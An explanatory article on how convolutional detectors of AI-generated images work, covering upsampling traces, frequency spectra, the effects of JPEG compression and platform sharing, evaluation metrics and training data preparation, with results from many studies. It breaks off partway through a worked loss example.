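# Detecting AI-generated images with convolutional classifiers: how detectors are built and what they can and cannot tell apart

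## The task, the images and how a detector is scored

An AI-image detector is a program that estimates whether a picture was made by a person, using a camera, a brush or drawing software, or by an image generator. Demand for detectors has grown along with the generators. Stable Diffusion and similar systems, which turn written descriptions into pictures, became publicly available in 2022 and had tens of millions of users by 2024, according to Thakur, Li and Stamp's *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026). Social media platforms, news desks and art marketplaces now have practical reasons to find out which pictures are generated. Many detectors are convolutional neural networks, a type of image classifier first developed to recognise handwriting and everyday objects.

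### From pixels to a score

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for its amounts of red, green and blue. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for classifiers, is therefore a block of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A detector is a function f that turns this block, x, into a single score between 0 and 1:

s = f(x)

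A higher score s means the detector rates the image as more likely to be AI-generated. The person running the detector picks a threshold t and labels the image AI-generated when s is above t. The score is not necessarily a probability, although it looks like one. Among images that score 0.9, the share that are actually AI-generated could be well above or below 90%, depending on which images people submit.

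The detector f takes only the pixel grid as input, so it misses a lot of useful evidence. The grid doesn't include metadata, the notes stored in an image file about the camera, the date or the editing software, or the cryptographic signatures that some cameras and programs attach. An invisible watermark is in the pixels, but reading it reliably takes a separate program built for that watermark. The detector also has no knowledge of the event shown, so it cannot check whether a station really flooded, as a journalist could by phoning the station.

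Working from pixels is still useful because the other evidence is often missing. Thakur and colleagues note that signatures and provenance tags may be absent or unreliable on social media, in messaging apps, and in reposted or edited files. They would use a detector's output as a reason to check further, not as proof, partly because a wrong accusation can damage a human artist's reputation.

### How a convolutional network works

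The basic operation is the convolution. A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights, often three by three. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the nine products. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and does the same again. Take this filter:

```
 0  -1   0
-1   4  -1
 0  -1   0
```

and this strip from one colour channel of an image, which brightens smoothly from left to right except for one pixel that is 8 too high:

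```
100  102  104  106
100  110  104  106
100  102  104  106
```

With the filter centred on the odd pixel, the sum is 4 × 110 − 102 − 100 − 104 − 102 = 32. One pixel to the right, it is 4 × 104 − 104 − 110 − 106 − 104 = −8. If the odd pixel were 102, like the pixels above and below it, both sums would be 0. The filter therefore cancels out smooth shading and gives a large number wherever a pixel differs from its surroundings, even if a person would barely see the difference. Training adjusts the weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

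Sliding one filter over the whole image produces a new grid, called a channel. A layer applies many filters, and each produces its own channel. A colour image already has three channels, so a first-layer filter is really 3 × 3 × 3, with 27 weights, and a layer with 64 such filters turns 3 channels into 64. A non-linear step follows, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero (the −8 above would become 0). Without this step, a stack of layers could do no more than one large layer.

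The next layer runs its filters over the previous layer's channels. Each number in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 patch of the image, each number in the second on a 5 × 5 patch, and each number in the third on a 7 × 7 patch. Early layers can therefore detect only edges and fine texture, which later layers combine into larger patterns, such as an eye or a window frame.

Pooling shrinks the grids along the way. Max pooling cuts a channel into blocks of two by two and keeps the largest number in each, so a block holding 32, 0, 4 and 12 becomes 32. Average pooling takes the mean instead, which here is 12. Both halve the grid's width and height, which saves computation and lets later filters cover a larger patch of the image. Pooling also loses fine detail, which hardly matters for finding a dog but can matter a good deal for a detector that relies on small differences between neighbouring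 pixels.

After the last convolutional layers, most modern networks average each remaining channel down to one number. In ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2016, this leaves 2,048 numbers. Everything up to that point is called the backbone. The head, a small final layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts z to a score s between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88.

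Most developers start with a backbone that has already been trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories such as dog breeds and kitchen tools. They replace its 1,000-way head with one that has a single output, then train on images labelled human-made or AI-generated. The earlier ImageNet training, called pretraining, gives the backbone working filters for edges, textures and shapes, so the new task needs fewer images. Pretraining is an imperfect match for detection because it rewards a network for giving a blurry spaniel and a sharp spaniel the same label, whereas a detector may have to separate two equally sharp spaniels by how the images were made.

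Thakur and colleagues compare five backbones that vary widely in size. Four are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: EfficientNet-B0 with 5.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly filter weights), ResNet-18 with 11.7 million, ResNet-50 with 25.6 million, and ConvNeXt-Base with 88.6 million. The fifth, CLIP ViT-L/14, has 307.4 million parameters and is instead a transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other from the first layer on. It was pretrained by matching 400 million images with their captions.

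### The generators

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, were the leading technique until about 2021. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Because the discriminator is itself a kind of detector, every finished GAN has already been trained to get past one. This training did not make GAN images undetectable. Thakur and colleagues mention checkerboard-like patterns that often come from upsampling, the step that enlarges a small grid into a big one.

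Diffusion models then took over. To train one, a developer adds random noise to real images and trains a network to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Thakur and colleagues used 28 steps for each of the 10,000 test images they made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which took about 3.2 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

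Repeatedly removing noise from a full-size image takes a lot of computation, most of which latent diffusion avoids. An encoder network first learns to compress images into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the model removes noise from the latent instead. In the early Stable Diffusion models, an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colours corresponds to a latent of 64 × 64 with four channels, which has 48 times fewer numbers. After the last step, a second network, the decoder, expands the latent into a full-size image. The decoder produces every pixel that a user receives, whatever the prompt was, so it is an obvious place to look for a trace, meaning a statistical regularity that the generator leaves in its images.

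Up to Stable Diffusion 2.1, the part that removes the noise was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input and then enlarges it again, with direct links between layers of matching size. Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead uses a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and relates them all to one another, much as CLIP does with an image. The decoder is still convolutional. Because a newer generator can share only some parts with an older one, how well a detector trained on the older one works on the newer one depends heavily on which parts produced the traces it learned to detect.

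### Scoring a detector

Suppose somebody tests a detector on 100 human-made and 100 AI-generated images. To keep the arithmetic short, let this invented detector give only four different scores:

| Score | Human-made images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 50 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector calls every image in the bottom two rows AI-generated. It catches 30 + 50 = 80 of the 100 AI-generated images, and this share, 80%, is the recall. It also wrongly flags 8 + 2 = 10 of the 100 human-made ones, a false positive rate of 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall and the share of human-made images that the detector correctly passes, here (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. Moving the threshold changes all three:

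| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 40% | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 2% | 74% |

Balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5 in this example, but a newspaper that is especially worried about false accusations might still prefer 0.8. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Balanced accuracy averages the two shares, instead of counting all correct answers together, because test sets often contain more images of one kind than the other. AI-ArtBench, the collection on which Thakur and colleagues trained their detectors, has 60,000 human artworks and 125,015 AI-generated ones. A program that always answered "AI-generated" would be right on 68% of the full collection, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

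The AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold, so it is the same for all three rows of the second table. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen human-made one, with a tie counting as half. The 200 images form 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The AI-generated image scores higher in 8,500 of them and ties in 1,090, so the AUC is (8,500 + 545) / 10,000, or about 0.90. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", because it equals the area under a graph of recall against false positive rate across all thresholds.

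This makes the AUC convenient for comparing detectors but somewhat misleading for judging one in use. If all 200 scores were halved, the order of the images would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.90, but no score would exceed 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would catch none of the generated images.

### How well people do without a detector

Detectors are needed largely because people can't reliably spot AI-generated images, especially those from newer models. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults spotted images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for images from models released since 2025.

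Taken as a recall, 54% amounts to guessing only if people also call about half of all real photographs AI-generated, as they did in one small commercial test. In September 2025, the survey firm Conjointly showed 301 US adults six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images*. The participants correctly identified 52% of the AI-generated images and 49% of the real ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50.5%. In June 2023, the shares were 56% and 57%. Twelve images are too few to settle much, but the direction agrees with Das. Forty-two percent of the participants felt confident or extremely confident that they could tell the difference.

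The choice of images strongly affects the results of such tests. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found 54% correct, from 165 people who judged 20 images per session, but had chosen the 120 images in the pool for their difficulty. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images*, collected about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and found 62% correct, with better results on portraits than on landscapes. Participants in a study described in Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* were right about five times in six. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, remarked there that many of the fakes in circulation are quite obvious. People can therefore recognise careless AI-generated images, but have much more trouble with good output from recent models.

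Training helps people detect AI-generated images, at least those of faces. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Australian National University, 2026) describes a test of 125 people, 36 of them with exceptional face-recognition ability. Those with ordinary ability did only slightly better than chance. In a later experiment at the same university, some participants reached near-perfect accuracy after researchers trained them to attend to six characteristics of a face (Yildirim, *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, 2026). Training also improved professional intelligence analysts' ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, 2026).

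Even a well-trained person is too slow for a platform that receives millions of uploads. Pavão's participants took an average of 7.3 seconds per image, or roughly 490 images an hour. People and classifiers also use different evidence. Thakur and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that people rely on cues such as badly formed hands and shadows that fall the wrong way, and that expert artists tend to mistake unusual human art for AI work. Classifiers are more sensitive to faint statistical patterns, though small pixel changes that a person wouldn't notice can mislead them. A generator that gets hands and shadows right removes much of the evidence people rely on, but may still leave those patterns in the pixels.

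## What generators leave in the pixels, and what resizing and compression take away

Generators build large images from small grids of numbers. A GAN typically starts from a grid only a few numbers wide, and the decoder in latent diffusion starts from a small grid called the latent. The network enlarges the grid by filling in new values, and it does this in the same way across the whole image. This step, called upsampling, is the best understood source of the traces that generators leave in the pixels. Cameras also fill in values, because each point on most sensors records only one of the three colours, but they do it in a different pattern.

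### Doubling a row of pixels

The simplest way to double the length of a row of pixels is to repeat each one. The row (10, 14, 9) becomes (10, 10, 14, 14, 9, 9), and the differences between neighbours are 0, 4, 0, −5, 0. Every second difference is zero whatever the picture shows, which would almost never happen in a photograph.

Generators run convolutions after upsampling, which removes the exact zeros. Suppose the next filter replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The four middle pixels become 11, 13, 12.75 and 10.25, with differences of 2, −0.25 and −2.5. These differences still alternate between two formulas. The 2 and the −2.5 are half the gaps between adjacent values in the original row (4 and −5), while the −0.25 is a quarter of the gap between values two places apart in that row (10 and 9). A convolution uses the same weights everywhere, so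 this alternation continues across the whole image. A classifier trained on many thousands of images can learn it statistically, though nobody could spot it in a single pixel.

Actual generators apply many filters and non-linear steps, which weaken this pattern but usually don't erase it. They also double the resolution more than once. A decoder that goes from a width of 64 to 512 doubles it three times, so a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels after the first doubling repeats every 8 pixels after the third.

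### The same step as a spectrum

Researchers usually search for repeating patterns with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of waves. The resulting spectrum, X(ω), gives the strength of the wave at each frequency ω. Frequencies run from 0, for constant brightness, to π, for brightness that alternates from one pixel to the next, the finest pattern a grid can hold. Gradual shading consists of low frequencies, and fine texture and noise of high ones.

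Some generators upsample by inserting zeros, which turns the row into (10, 0, 14, 0, 9, 0), and then use a learned filter to fill the gaps. The value x(n) at position n moves to position 2n, so the new spectrum is

Y(ω) = Σ x(n) e^(−iω·2n) = X(2ω)

As ω goes from 0 to π, 2ω goes from 0 to 2π, so the lower half of the new range holds the entire old spectrum, squeezed to half its width. The upper half holds the same strengths in reverse order, because the spectrum of a row of real numbers is symmetric about π. For example, inserting zeros into the flat row (12, 12, 12) gives (12, 0, 12, 0, 12, 0), which turns an area of plain colour into the finest possible stripes.

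Later filters have to remove this mirrored copy, and they usually remove only part of it. For instance, repeating each pixel is the same as inserting zeros and then adding to each value its left-hand neighbour. That filter multiplies the strength at frequency ω by 2 cos(ω/2), which is 2 for constant brightness and 0 for the finest stripes, so it removes the copy completely in flat areas but only partly elsewhere. A wave that repeats every 4 pixels in the small row repeats every 8 in the doubled one, and its mirrored copy, which repeats every 2⅔ pixels, is still 41% as strong as the wave after filtering.

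Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, showed how upsampling distorted the frequencies in images from the GANs of the time. Zero insertion left the images with too much high-frequency content, and interpolation, which fills the gaps with averages of neighbouring values, left them with too little. The filters after upsampling could in principle have corrected either fault, but most were only 3 × 3, too small to cut out such a wide band of frequencies even when three layers were used.

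A very simple detector could find this fault. Durall and colleagues converted each image to greyscale, computed its spectrum, and added up the strengths in rings of equal frequency, which gave a single curve showing the strength at each frequency. A basic classifier using these curves separated real from generated faces with 100% accuracy on two collections, and 16 labelled training images were enough. On a third collection, of small faces cut from manipulated videos, accuracy was 85% per frame.

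They also repaired the fault by adding a penalty for wrong spectra to the GAN's training and putting three layers of 5 × 5 filters at the end of the network, which brought the spectra close to those of real photographs. Upsampling traces therefore result from particular design choices that a developer can change. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) cites later work in which a small change to a GAN's upsampling layer defeated frequency-based detectors.

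### What diffusion models leave behind

When diffusion models replaced GANs, it wasn't obvious that they would leave similar traces. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) tested this by running a noise-removal filter on 1,000 images from each generator and subtracting the filtered images from the originals, which leaves residuals that are mostly noise. Averaging the 1,000 residuals cancels what differs between images and keeps what they share, and a repeating pattern then appears as bright peaks in the spectrum.

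All the GANs had strong peaks, and so did the diffusion models GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and its successor, Stable Diffusion. The peaks were much weaker for DALL·E 2 and for ADM, an early diffusion model that works directly on pixels and has no decoder. The lack of a decoder can't fully explain ADM's weak peaks, because GLIDE doesn't use latents either and its peaks were strong.

In Stable Diffusion, the decoder seems to be the main source of these traces. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes a test in which real photographs went through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no diffusion. This alone reproduced 97.3% of the change in spectrum found in images that the model had partly repainted, and adding the denoising network contributed another 1.6%. The denoising steps could matter more when the model generates a whole image, because partial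 repainting is a narrower task.

A decoder's trace can be very specific. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tests for it by passing an image through an autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together), since an image that has already been through one changes very little the second time. With the exact decoder of each of four Stable Diffusion versions, the test caught 94–100% of that version's images at a false positive rate of 5%. With nearly identical decoders, it caught only 7–42%.

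Measurements on several commercial and open models suggest that new generators still produce the peaks, although *S^2F-Net* (2026) states that better upsampling has largely suppressed them. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) found peaks in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3, typically for patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. They built a detector that uses no learning and averages the strength of the spectrum at the points where an 8-pixel pattern would put peaks. At a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, it caught all the Flux 1.1 Pro images and 98.5% of those from DALL·E 3, but 59% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. A version for 16-pixel patterns caught 97% of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 images.

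Mandelli and colleagues then erased the peaks and ran five neural detectors on the altered images. One lost about half its recall, and the other four lost between nothing and a quarter on average. Most neural detectors must therefore be using other evidence, at least when the peaks are missing, and nobody has fully identified it. The peaks show that generators leave traces, but they don't reliably show which traces a particular trained network uses.

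### Moving from one generator to another

Corvi and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one generator works on others. Their best detector was a ResNet-50 without the usual downsampling in its first layer. They trained one copy on 362,000 images from ProGAN, a GAN from 2017, and another on 200,000 from Latent Diffusion. The AUCs below are for untouched images and for "processed" ones, which the team cropped, resized to 200 × 200 pixels and saved as JPEGs.

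| Test images from | Trained on ProGAN, untouched | Trained on ProGAN, processed | Trained on Latent Diffusion, processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| ADM | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

A detector trained on Latent Diffusion images was almost perfect on Stable Diffusion, which has similar peaks, but much worse on DALL·E 2 and ADM, whose peaks are weak. How well a detector transfers seems to depend on whether the generators share traces, which two diffusion models may not. The 0.95 for untouched DALL·E 2 images is probably too high, because the real photographs were JPEG files and the generated images weren't, and a detector can learn that difference instead of the generator's traces.

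### Two detectors designed around traces

Most generators double their grids, so a detector that responds to traces of this doubling might also work on generators it was never trained on. *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called neighbouring pixel relationships, or NPR. NPR divides each colour channel into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and subtracts the top-left pixel's value from all four. A block of 120, 121, 119 and 123 becomes 0, 1, −1 and 3. A block 100 levels brighter gives the same result, so the subtraction removes most of the information about the subject and the lighting. A small convolutional network with 1.44 million parameters then classifies the grid of differences.

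Tan and colleagues trained this network only on ProGAN pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses, together with real photographs. Its mean accuracy over 28 generators was 92.2%, while none of the earlier detectors they compared it with exceeded 80.6%. It scored 97.4% on the first version of Stable Diffusion but only 77.4% on Midjourney and 75.8% on one set of ADM images. Blocks of 3 × 3 worked less well than blocks of 2 × 2, as one would expect if doubling causes the trace.

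The trace has proved less universal than those results suggested. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.42 for NPR, worse than guessing, on images from a 2026 competition. The competition's dataset covers 42 generators and 36 kinds of processing (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*).

Another approach is to look at the overall shape of the spectrum. In natural photographs, the power at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f². Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, found that diffusion images depart from this curve increasingly at higher frequencies, because they lack some fine detail. They attribute the shortfall to the final denoising steps, where the image is nearly clean and the remaining noise is hard to predict. If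 they're right, even a model without a decoder would leave some trace.

Their method, F²C, computes the spectrum of an image, multiplies it by a weight w(f), and turns the result back into an image for a ResNet-50 to classify:

w(f) = 0 for f ≤ 0.1

w(f) = (e^(k(f)/2) − 1) / f for f > 0.1, with k(f) = −0.2f² + 0.8f − 0.05

The curve k(f) is fitted to the measured gap between real and generated spectra. Everything below the cut-off disappears, including most of the broad shading. The weight is about 0.26 at f = 0.2 and 0.32 at f = 0.5, and hardly changes above that.

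Zhang and colleagues trained F²C on 40,000 ADM images and 40,000 photographs. It averaged 99.91% accuracy on seven generators from GenImage, a widely used test collection. The same ResNet-50 given ordinary colour images averaged 63.86%, and NPR, retrained on the same data, averaged 76.03%. Setting the cut-off to zero lowered F²C's average only to 99.40%, so most of the gain comes from weighting the higher frequencies.

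Accuracy this close to 100% should be treated with some caution, since GenImage's real and generated pictures also differ in file format. Zhang and colleagues found that blur, added noise and JPEG compression made little difference, but they tested this only on images from ADM, the generator used in training. It is still unknown how well F²C would do on compressed images from a generator it wasn't trained on.

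### How JPEG removes a trace

JPEG, the usual format for photographs online, saves space by discarding fine detail that people barely notice. The encoder separates brightness from colour, often stores the colour at half the width and height, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from flat to very fine, with a number called a coefficient giving the amount of each pattern.

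The loss happens in the next stage, quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies that number by the same step size. With a step size of 16, a coefficient of 30 becomes 2 and is decoded as 32. A coefficient of 7 becomes 0, and the decoder cannot recover it. Step sizes are generally larger for finer patterns, and they all grow as the quality setting goes down.

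Suppose a generator has left a faint checkerboard in a patch of smooth sky, with pixels alternately 2 levels too bright and 2 levels too dark. Its largest coefficient is about 13, for the finest of the 64 patterns. At quality 85, the standard step for that pattern is 30, and 13/30 = 0.43 rounds to 0. The checkerboard's other coefficients also round to 0, so the saved file contains no checkerboard. In a patch with more texture, part of it might survive.

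JPEG also leaves a trace, because its blocks meet every 8 pixels, often with a small jump in brightness. Three doublings in a decoder produce the same spacing. Mandelli and colleagues therefore used only uncompressed images, and they expect that simple JPEG compression would easily fool their peak-averaging detector.

### Shrinking or cropping

Shrinking an image works as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow waves and removes fast ones. A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, so if software shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to 224, a factor of 4.57, the new grid can't hold anything that repeated faster than every 9.1 of the old pixels. Patterns with a period of 4 or 8 pixels no longer fit, but the 16-pixel pattern does. Good resizing software smooths the fast waves away first. Cruder software skips the smoothing, and they turn into false, slower waves.

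This matters even if nobody has tampered with the file, because many detectors shrink their own input. A network that takes 224 × 224 pixels usually comes with code that resizes each picture to roughly that size. The practice comes from object recognition, where it is sensible, but in a detector it may remove the generator's traces before the first convolution runs.

Cropping avoids this. A 224 × 224 crop covers only 4.8% of a 1,024 × 1,024 picture but leaves its pixel values unchanged, while shrinking the whole picture to that size mixes about 21 original pixels into each new one. Corvi and colleagues recommend training on crops, combining the scores of several crops into one result, and avoiding any shrinking in the network's first layers.

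Cropping has drawbacks too. A single crop may contain only blank wall, and it can't show whether the shadows are consistent across the scene. Scoring all sixteen non-overlapping crops that fit into a 1,024 × 1,024 image takes sixteen times the computation of scoring one.

Resizing doesn't always destroy the evidence, either. In the table above, the detector trained on Latent Diffusion reached an AUC of 1.00 on Stable Diffusion images after both resizing and JPEG compression. It had trained on heavily altered images, and some of the trace is evidently coarse enough to survive. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that diffusion models leave traces at low and medium frequencies as well as high ones, which would help explain the result. F²C discards the lowest frequencies as uninformative, but the two findings may not conflict, because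 a trace can be present at low frequencies and still add little for a detector that already has clean high ones.

Detectors that depend on finer traces degrade more. Pandey also trained a detector on real photographs and copies of them passed through autoencoders. Resizing an image once and then saving it as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered this detector's performance by 19–27 percentage points.

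### Images that people have shared

Social media platforms shrink and compress images as a matter of routine. For Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato's *TrueFake* (2025), the team uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to each of three platforms, downloaded them again and worked out what had happened to the files:

| Platform | Resizing | JPEG quality |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Down to 720 pixels wide | 61 to 92, depending on the image |
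| X | Down to 1,200 pixels wide | 87 |
| Telegram | Down to 800 pixels high | 85 |

X left images of up to 768 × 768 pixels alone.

Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on unshared images only, with StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion XL as the generators. One of them, NPR, caught every unshared StyleGAN2 image, but only 4% of those shared on X, 1% on Telegram and none on Facebook. For Stable Diffusion XL, its recall fell from 100% to 62% after X, 32% after Telegram and 21% after Facebook. X leaves small images unchanged, including those from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and NPR's recall on these was 43% both before and after sharing there. It dropped to 8% after Facebook, so the loss evidently came from the processing rather than the upload itself.

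A ResNet-50 trained on blurred, noisy and compressed images did far better. It still detected every Stable Diffusion XL image from all three platforms, and 85–100% of those from StyleGAN2. A detector built on CLIP, also trained with JPEG compression, detected the most shared fakes overall because it did better on generators missing from the training data. It detected 93–97% of the shared StyleGAN3 images, whereas the ResNet-50 detected 46% of those from Facebook and almost none from X or Telegram. Sharing could also cause detectors to label real photographs as generated. MISLNet, another convolutional detector, correctly classified 99% of one set of real faces before sharing, but only 41% after they were shared on Facebook.

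Pictures often go through several platforms, and sometimes through a printer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, collected 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images into RRDataset and made two altered versions of each. They sent one through messaging and social platforms two to six times. They "re-digitised" the other, by scanning or photographing a printout or by photographing a screen or projection. They tested 17 detectors, nearly all of them fine-tuned on part of the dataset. These are the recalls of six:

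| Detector | Original | Shared | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| CNNSpot | 72.4% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| NPR | 49.2% | 28.1% | 38.7% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

SAFE had the highest recall of any detector on the original images and the lowest after sharing. It crops images instead of shrinking them, which preserves fine traces, but cropping can't recover traces that a platform has already removed. After sharing, its accuracy on real photographs rose from 88% to 99% because it classified almost every image as real. Its balanced accuracy on shared images was 49.9%, no better than chance.

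DIRE, which measures how closely a diffusion model can reconstruct an image, held up under repeated sharing but failed almost completely on re-digitised pictures. A detector's result on compressed files is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a photographed screen. DRCT-ConvB, which uses a ConvNeXt backbone and trains on images that a diffusion model has redrawn, had the best overall accuracy at 89.6%, but it also missed about a third of the re-digitised fakes. AIDE's performance dropped the least across sharing and re-digitisation. Li and colleagues think this is because it also uses CLIP features, which relate to what the picture shows and stay mostly intact when the picture is photographed again. The recall of a newer detector, *SPECTRA-Net* (2026), also fell on re-digitised images, from 76.7% to 45.4%.

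Re-digitising is an especially hard test because a photograph of a printed AI image is also a real photograph. It contains a real camera's noise, and the lens, the viewing angle and the new pixel grid have distorted whatever traces the generator left. Li and colleagues still count it as AI-generated, which makes sense for a newsroom checking a poster or a slide, but the pixels may contain little evidence for that label. People who want to pass off a generated image as real can also process it to weaken its traces.

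Recall also fell for human volunteers who judged everyday scenes, from 65% on the originals to 47% on shared images and 42% on re-digitised ones. After the volunteers had seen a few more examples, it recovered to 66% and 63%, respectively.

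## How a detector is trained, step by step

A developer trains a detector on images labelled 1 if they are AI-generated and 0 if they are human-made. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its scores closer to the labels. Much of the work is in preparing the images beforehand, because the network will learn to use any difference between the two classes, even one unrelated to how the images were made.

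### Collecting the images

If the human-made images were all landscapes and the AI-generated images were all portraits, a network could score almost perfectly by detecting faces. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, and they usually guard against it by matching the content of the two classes.

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (*REALIS*, 2026) started with 13 million images from the web and kept 2.9 million after removing duplicates, watermarked images, collages and poor-quality files. One AI model described each remaining image, another rewrote the description as a prompt of roughly 35 to 50 words, and three or four generators each made a picture from it. A photograph of a dog on a beach therefore has several generated counterparts showing much the same scene. The team then applied the same limits on image characteristics to the real and generated images, since filtering only one group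 would have created a new difference between them. Some newer methods match the two more closely by having a generator reconstruct the real photograph itself.

Real and generated training images need to match in file format and metadata as well as content. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, re-saved all their images as JPEGs and deleted the metadata, because a detector can easily learn to separate them by file format instead of by what the images show.

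### Splitting and balancing

The developer divides the images into a training set for adjusting the detector's weights, a validation set for making choices such as when to stop training, and a test set for evaluating the finished detector. If the same picture, or a near-copy, appears in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures what the detector has memorized. A random split doesn't prevent this when several images come from one prompt, so Gushchin and colleagues keep each real image and all its generated counterparts in the same set.

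A pretrained backbone can also introduce overlap between training and test data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) cites a finding that up to 21.5% of the images in some standard test sets were also in CLIP's pretraining data. This is probably less harmful than overlap with the detector's own training set, because CLIP's pretraining images weren't labeled as real or generated.

The classes may also differ in size. Thakur and colleagues, in their study of AI art, had 40,000 human artworks available for training and 105,015 AI-generated ones from two generators. They randomly discarded AI images until each generator had 40,000, spread evenly over ten art styles. After they set aside a validation set, 35,000 human-made and 70,000 AI-generated images remained for training. They made up for the remaining imbalance with class weights:

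w = N / (2 × N_c)

Here N is the total number of training images and N_c is the number in class c. The weight is 105,000 / 70,000 = 1.5 for a human-made image and 105,000 / 140,000 = 0.75 for an AI-generated one. Each class then has the same total weight, 52,500. A simpler method is undersampling, which discards images from the larger class until the two classes are the same size, but this leaves less training data.

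### Preparing the pixels

The network needs inputs of a fixed size, so the developer must crop or resize each image. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) describes resizing the whole image as the most common method, but *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) trains a ResNet-50 on 224 × 224 pixel crops and pads any image that is too small.

Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, compared resizing with cropping using 36 generators in order of release. They trained on the older generators, tested on the next four, then moved forward in time and repeated the process. EfficientNet-B0 had an average AUC of 0.888 when trained and tested on resized images, and 0.865 when trained on crops and tested on a mixture of crops and resized images. The difference was negligible for ResNet-50.

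This seems to conflict with Corvi and colleagues' advice to avoid shrinking images. One likely reason is that the benchmark's test images go through up to three rounds of JPEG compression, which would remove many of the fine traces that cropping is meant to preserve. Cropping helps more when the files are close to their original state.

The developer then normalises the pixel values, putting them on the scale used in the backbone's pretraining. For ImageNet backbones, this means dividing each value by 255, subtracting ImageNet's average for that colour, and dividing by the standard deviation. The red average is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so a red value of 200 becomes (0.784 − 0.485) / 0.229 = 1.31. This step loses no detail, because a difference of one brightness level is preserved as a difference of about 0.017.

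### The loss, worked for one image

The head converts its total z, also called the logit, into the score s. Training needs a measure of how wrong that score is, and detectors generally use binary cross-entropy:

L = −w × [y ln(s) + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

The label y is 1 or 0, so only one of the two terms counts for any image. Take an image with a logit of 2, and therefore a score of 0.881:

| True label | Unweighted loss | Class weight | Weighted loss | Slope |
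|---|---|---|---|---|
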